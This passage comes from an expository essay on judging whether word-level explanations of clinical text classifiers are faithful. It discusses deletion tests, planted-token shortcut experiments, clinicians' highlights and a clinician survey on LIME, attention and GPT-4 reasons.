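The third reply is to show by other means that an explanation is faithful before comparing it with the highlights. A mismatch can then be due only to the model or the highlights, and a clinician can help decide which. In the template case, any physician would recognise that "Seen and examined today" is not evidence of pneumonia, so the team would know that it had to fix the classifier.

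Looking for mismatches seems the best use of highlights, but an audit that does only this can miss a shortcut that resembles good evidence. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to examine a model that predicts when patients will leave hospital. The model relied on words in the notes that referred explicitly to discharge. A clinician asked to highlight signs of an approaching discharge might have marked the same words. The explanation would then have matched the highlights, even though such words can reveal a decision that staff have already made.

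Cho and colleagues masked these words in the training notes and retrained the model. Its predictions became more cautious and its probabilities closer to how often patients actually left, but it was not consistently better at distinguishing the two groups of patients. This is a reasonable result for an audit, because removing a shortcut often lowers the score on test notes that contain the same shortcut.

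The third reply also depends on showing separately that the explanation is faithful, which is hard. Jacovi and Goldberg think that no explanation method will be completely faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. A hospital would therefore need evidence about its own classifier, and a good result for SHAP on film reviews would not be enough.

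### Deletion tests

The most common tests of faithfulness delete words and record the change in the output, so they need no clinician. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures. If $f(x)$ is the model's probability for the predicted class given the whole document $x$, and $e$ is the set of words in the explanation, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } e)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(e \text{ alone})$$

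Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that mattered should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because those words alone should produce much the same output. (Some researchers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.) In the template case, the classifier returns 0.80 with the phrase and 0.10 without it:

| Words in the explanation | F1 against the physician | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
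|---|---|---|---|
| "seen", "and", "examined", "today" | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| "fever", "shows", "consolidation", "pneumonia" | 0.75 | 0 | 0.70 |

Both deletion measures favour the faithful explanation, which the highlights ranked last.

A researcher can run the same tests on the clinician's highlights before using any explanation method. Deleting all four of the physician's words leaves the classifier's output at 0.80, so the classifier evidently doesn't need them, and the researcher should not expect a faithful explanation to match them. Metzner and colleagues measured the sufficiency of cancer specialists' highlights for a similar reason. They assumed the highlights were plausible because experts had made them, but did not assume they were faithful to the model.

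Miok and colleagues checked LIME's explanations of their classifier of long and short hospital stays by deleting words from the text. They tested LIME on 20 of their 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones. Deleting the one or two words that LIME ranked highest usually made the model's confidence drop sharply, while deleting random words lowered it less and more gradually. Further deletions changed little after the third or fourth word, so apparently only a few of LIME's top ten words mattered much to the prediction. A comparison of the top ten words with clinicians' highlights would give all ten the same weight.

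The same study shows how easily someone could improve a match without improving the explanation. After Miok and colleagues filtered underscores and words like "no" and "and" out of LIME's lists, the most frequent words included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera) and "ureteral". A physician would probably find the filtered lists much more sensible, but the filtering changed neither the model nor LIME's scores.

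Deletion tests also have weaknesses, since they work best when each word contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind the whole approach. Suppose a classifier returns 0.95 if a note contains "pneumonia" or "consolidation" and 0.10 if it contains neither. In a note with both, an explanation that selects only "pneumonia" has a comprehensiveness of zero, because "consolidation" keeps the output at 0.95. Its sufficiency is also zero, but zero is a perfect score on that measure. The researcher would need both measures to see that the explanation is correct but incomplete.

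The shortened notes are also unlike anything the model was trained on. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how much this can matter in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the explanation or had the explanation removed. Their system returned the original model's prediction for complete texts, but set the probability of the predicted class to zero when the explanation was missing.

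On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations or the accuracy on complete reviews. With the detector, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. Hospitals are unlikely to install such a detector, but the experiment shows that comprehensiveness depends on how a model treats damaged text, which can differ greatly between two models that behave identically on real notes.

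Some researchers try to avoid the problem by deleting the important words from all the training documents and training a new model. The new model has been trained on such text, but as Hsia and colleagues point out, it is no longer the model that the explanation was about. Deletion tests may also favour methods like LIME and SHAP, which choose words by observing the effect of removing them.

Sun notes that different faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions, and treats their validation as an open problem. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, studied this problem for explanations that language models write in words. The researchers edited models so that they themselves would know which of two explanations was true, then checked whether existing tests gave that explanation the better score. All the tests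 often did no better than chance. This result doesn't directly apply to deletion tests of word scores, but it is a reason not to trust a faithfulness test merely because its definition sounds right.

### Planted evidence

Researchers can instead create a case in which the right answer is known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) by inserting artificial tokens into film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one token always meant a positive label and another always meant a negative one. In two harder versions, the label depended on a pair of tokens. One token counted only if the other was present in the first of these, and the order of the tokens mattered in the second.

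They enlarged each training set by 20% with these altered texts, then checked that the models used the planted tokens. On new texts whose labels depended only on the tokens, models trained with the tokens were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, which is chance. The planted tokens were therefore the correct explanation, and a good explanation method should rank them first.

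The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, as a range over the three datasets. BERT is a widely used language model, and the LSTM is an older recurrent network. For methods with several settings, the table reports the result for one of the better ones.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
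| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM. Gradient times input was perfect on every one-token test with the LSTM, but found as few as 35% of the tokens when there were two. Even changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from a mask token to a padding token lowered its score on one BERT test from 0.71 to 0.14.

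The same approach would work for clinical notes. A team could add a meaningless code such as "ZX4" to some notes, make the label depend on it, train its classifier on notes with and without the code, and see which explanation methods find it. This would also be good practice for finding a template phrase, which is a similar kind of shortcut.

But a method that finds "ZX4" may still fail to explain how a classifier combines a fever, a cough and an X-ray report. The planted tokens are rare, always decisive and unrelated to the rest of the text, and clinical evidence usually has none of these properties. Bastings and colleagues also found that most methods did worse on longer texts. Their longest reviews averaged about 200 words, while discharge summaries can have well over a thousand. Training on planted evidence also changes the classifier, so the test provides only indirect evidence about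 how well a method explains the one a hospital uses. A method that misses an obvious shortcut can be ruled out, but finding the shortcut doesn't show that a method works on ordinary notes.

The best-performing method on BERT also gives no negative scores, so a team that wants to check evidence for the opposite class would have to use LIME or Integrated Gradients and accept more errors.

### Do highlights show how clinicians decide?

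It is also uncertain what the clinician's highlights represent. A physician may recognise pneumonia within seconds from the overall picture, then look for words that would convince a colleague. Her highlights would justify the diagnosis well but would be a poor record of how she reached it. DeYoung and colleagues describe their data in both ways, as human rationales "for decisions" and as rationales that annotators provide "justifying their categorizations".

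Researchers often collect highlights in a way that favours justification. The annotators of RD-IV-10 saw the hospital's codes before they looked for evidence, so they did not have to decide which codes applied. MDACE's coders chose the codes themselves, but they marked what would support a bill. When Roller and colleagues' physicians judged a patient's risk to be high, they included almost no factors that lowered it. They may also have been justifying their conclusions, although the patients may have had few such factors.

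A more direct test would be to show physicians a note one sentence at a time and ask for the probability of pneumonia after each. If a physician's estimate rises from 30% to 75% after "X-ray shows consolidation" and stays there after "Treated for pneumonia", the X-ray finding raised the estimate, even if the physician later highlights only "pneumonia". The order of the sentences would affect the result, so different physicians should see them in different orders. The procedure is slow and unlike normal reading, but it would measure how much each sentence changes a physician's estimate.

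A coder who has to defend a bill needs an accepted justification, and so does a physician who wants to check a prediction quickly. For these purposes, it hardly matters whether the justification describes the reasoning behind the decision. It does matter if someone claims that a classifier reasons like a physician because its explanations match physicians' highlights, since the explanations and highlights may not describe how the classifier and the physicians reached their decisions.

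### Matching highlights and being useful

An explanation may match the highlights without helping anyone, and even a helpful explanation may not be faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the second case with an invented system that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust predictions explained by punctuation, so they make better decisions, even though the marked text has nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

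Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinicians in the United States what they thought of four ways of explaining a model's predictions. About 78% of the clinicians were nurses and only three were doctors. The model used admission notes to predict whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital. Each participant saw one example of each kind of explanation: LIME, attention weights, similar past patients, and GPT-4's reasons for and against the prediction.

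Fifteen participants liked the written reasons best and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked attention weights first, and 21 complained that the words they highlighted had little to do with the outcome. Fourteen said LIME's words matched their own thinking. Clinicians therefore seem to find explanations more attractive when they resemble their own reasoning, so researchers who measure agreement with highlights are measuring something clinicians care about.

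But the most popular explanations had the weakest connection to the model. GPT-4 received the note and was asked for reasons for and against the predicted outcome, without any information about how the model had reached it. It could have written equally convincing reasons if the model had relied on a template. Eighteen participants agreed that the written reasons increased their confidence, which is desirable only when the prediction deserves it. The model was right for about 88% of test patients, while always predicting survival would have been right for about 90%. (Accuracy undersells a model that is meant to find the few patients who will die, but the comparison is still a reason for caution.)

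The survey measured participants' opinions rather than their decisions. Participants could tell whether an explanation looked relevant, but not whether it reflected how the model made its prediction. To find out whether explanations that match the highlights are useful, a researcher would have to include wrong predictions and count how often clinicians accept them.

An explanation that matches a physician's highlights could mislead her if it doesn't show what the classifier relied on. Suppose a patient at Hospital A has a fever and a cough from influenza, and the template classifier returns 0.80 for pneumonia because of the template. An explanation that selects "fever" and "cough" would match the physician's highlights, but it might persuade her to prescribe antibiotics the patient doesn't need. If the explanation instead selected "Seen and examined today", it would match none of her highlights,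 and she would rightly ignore the prediction.
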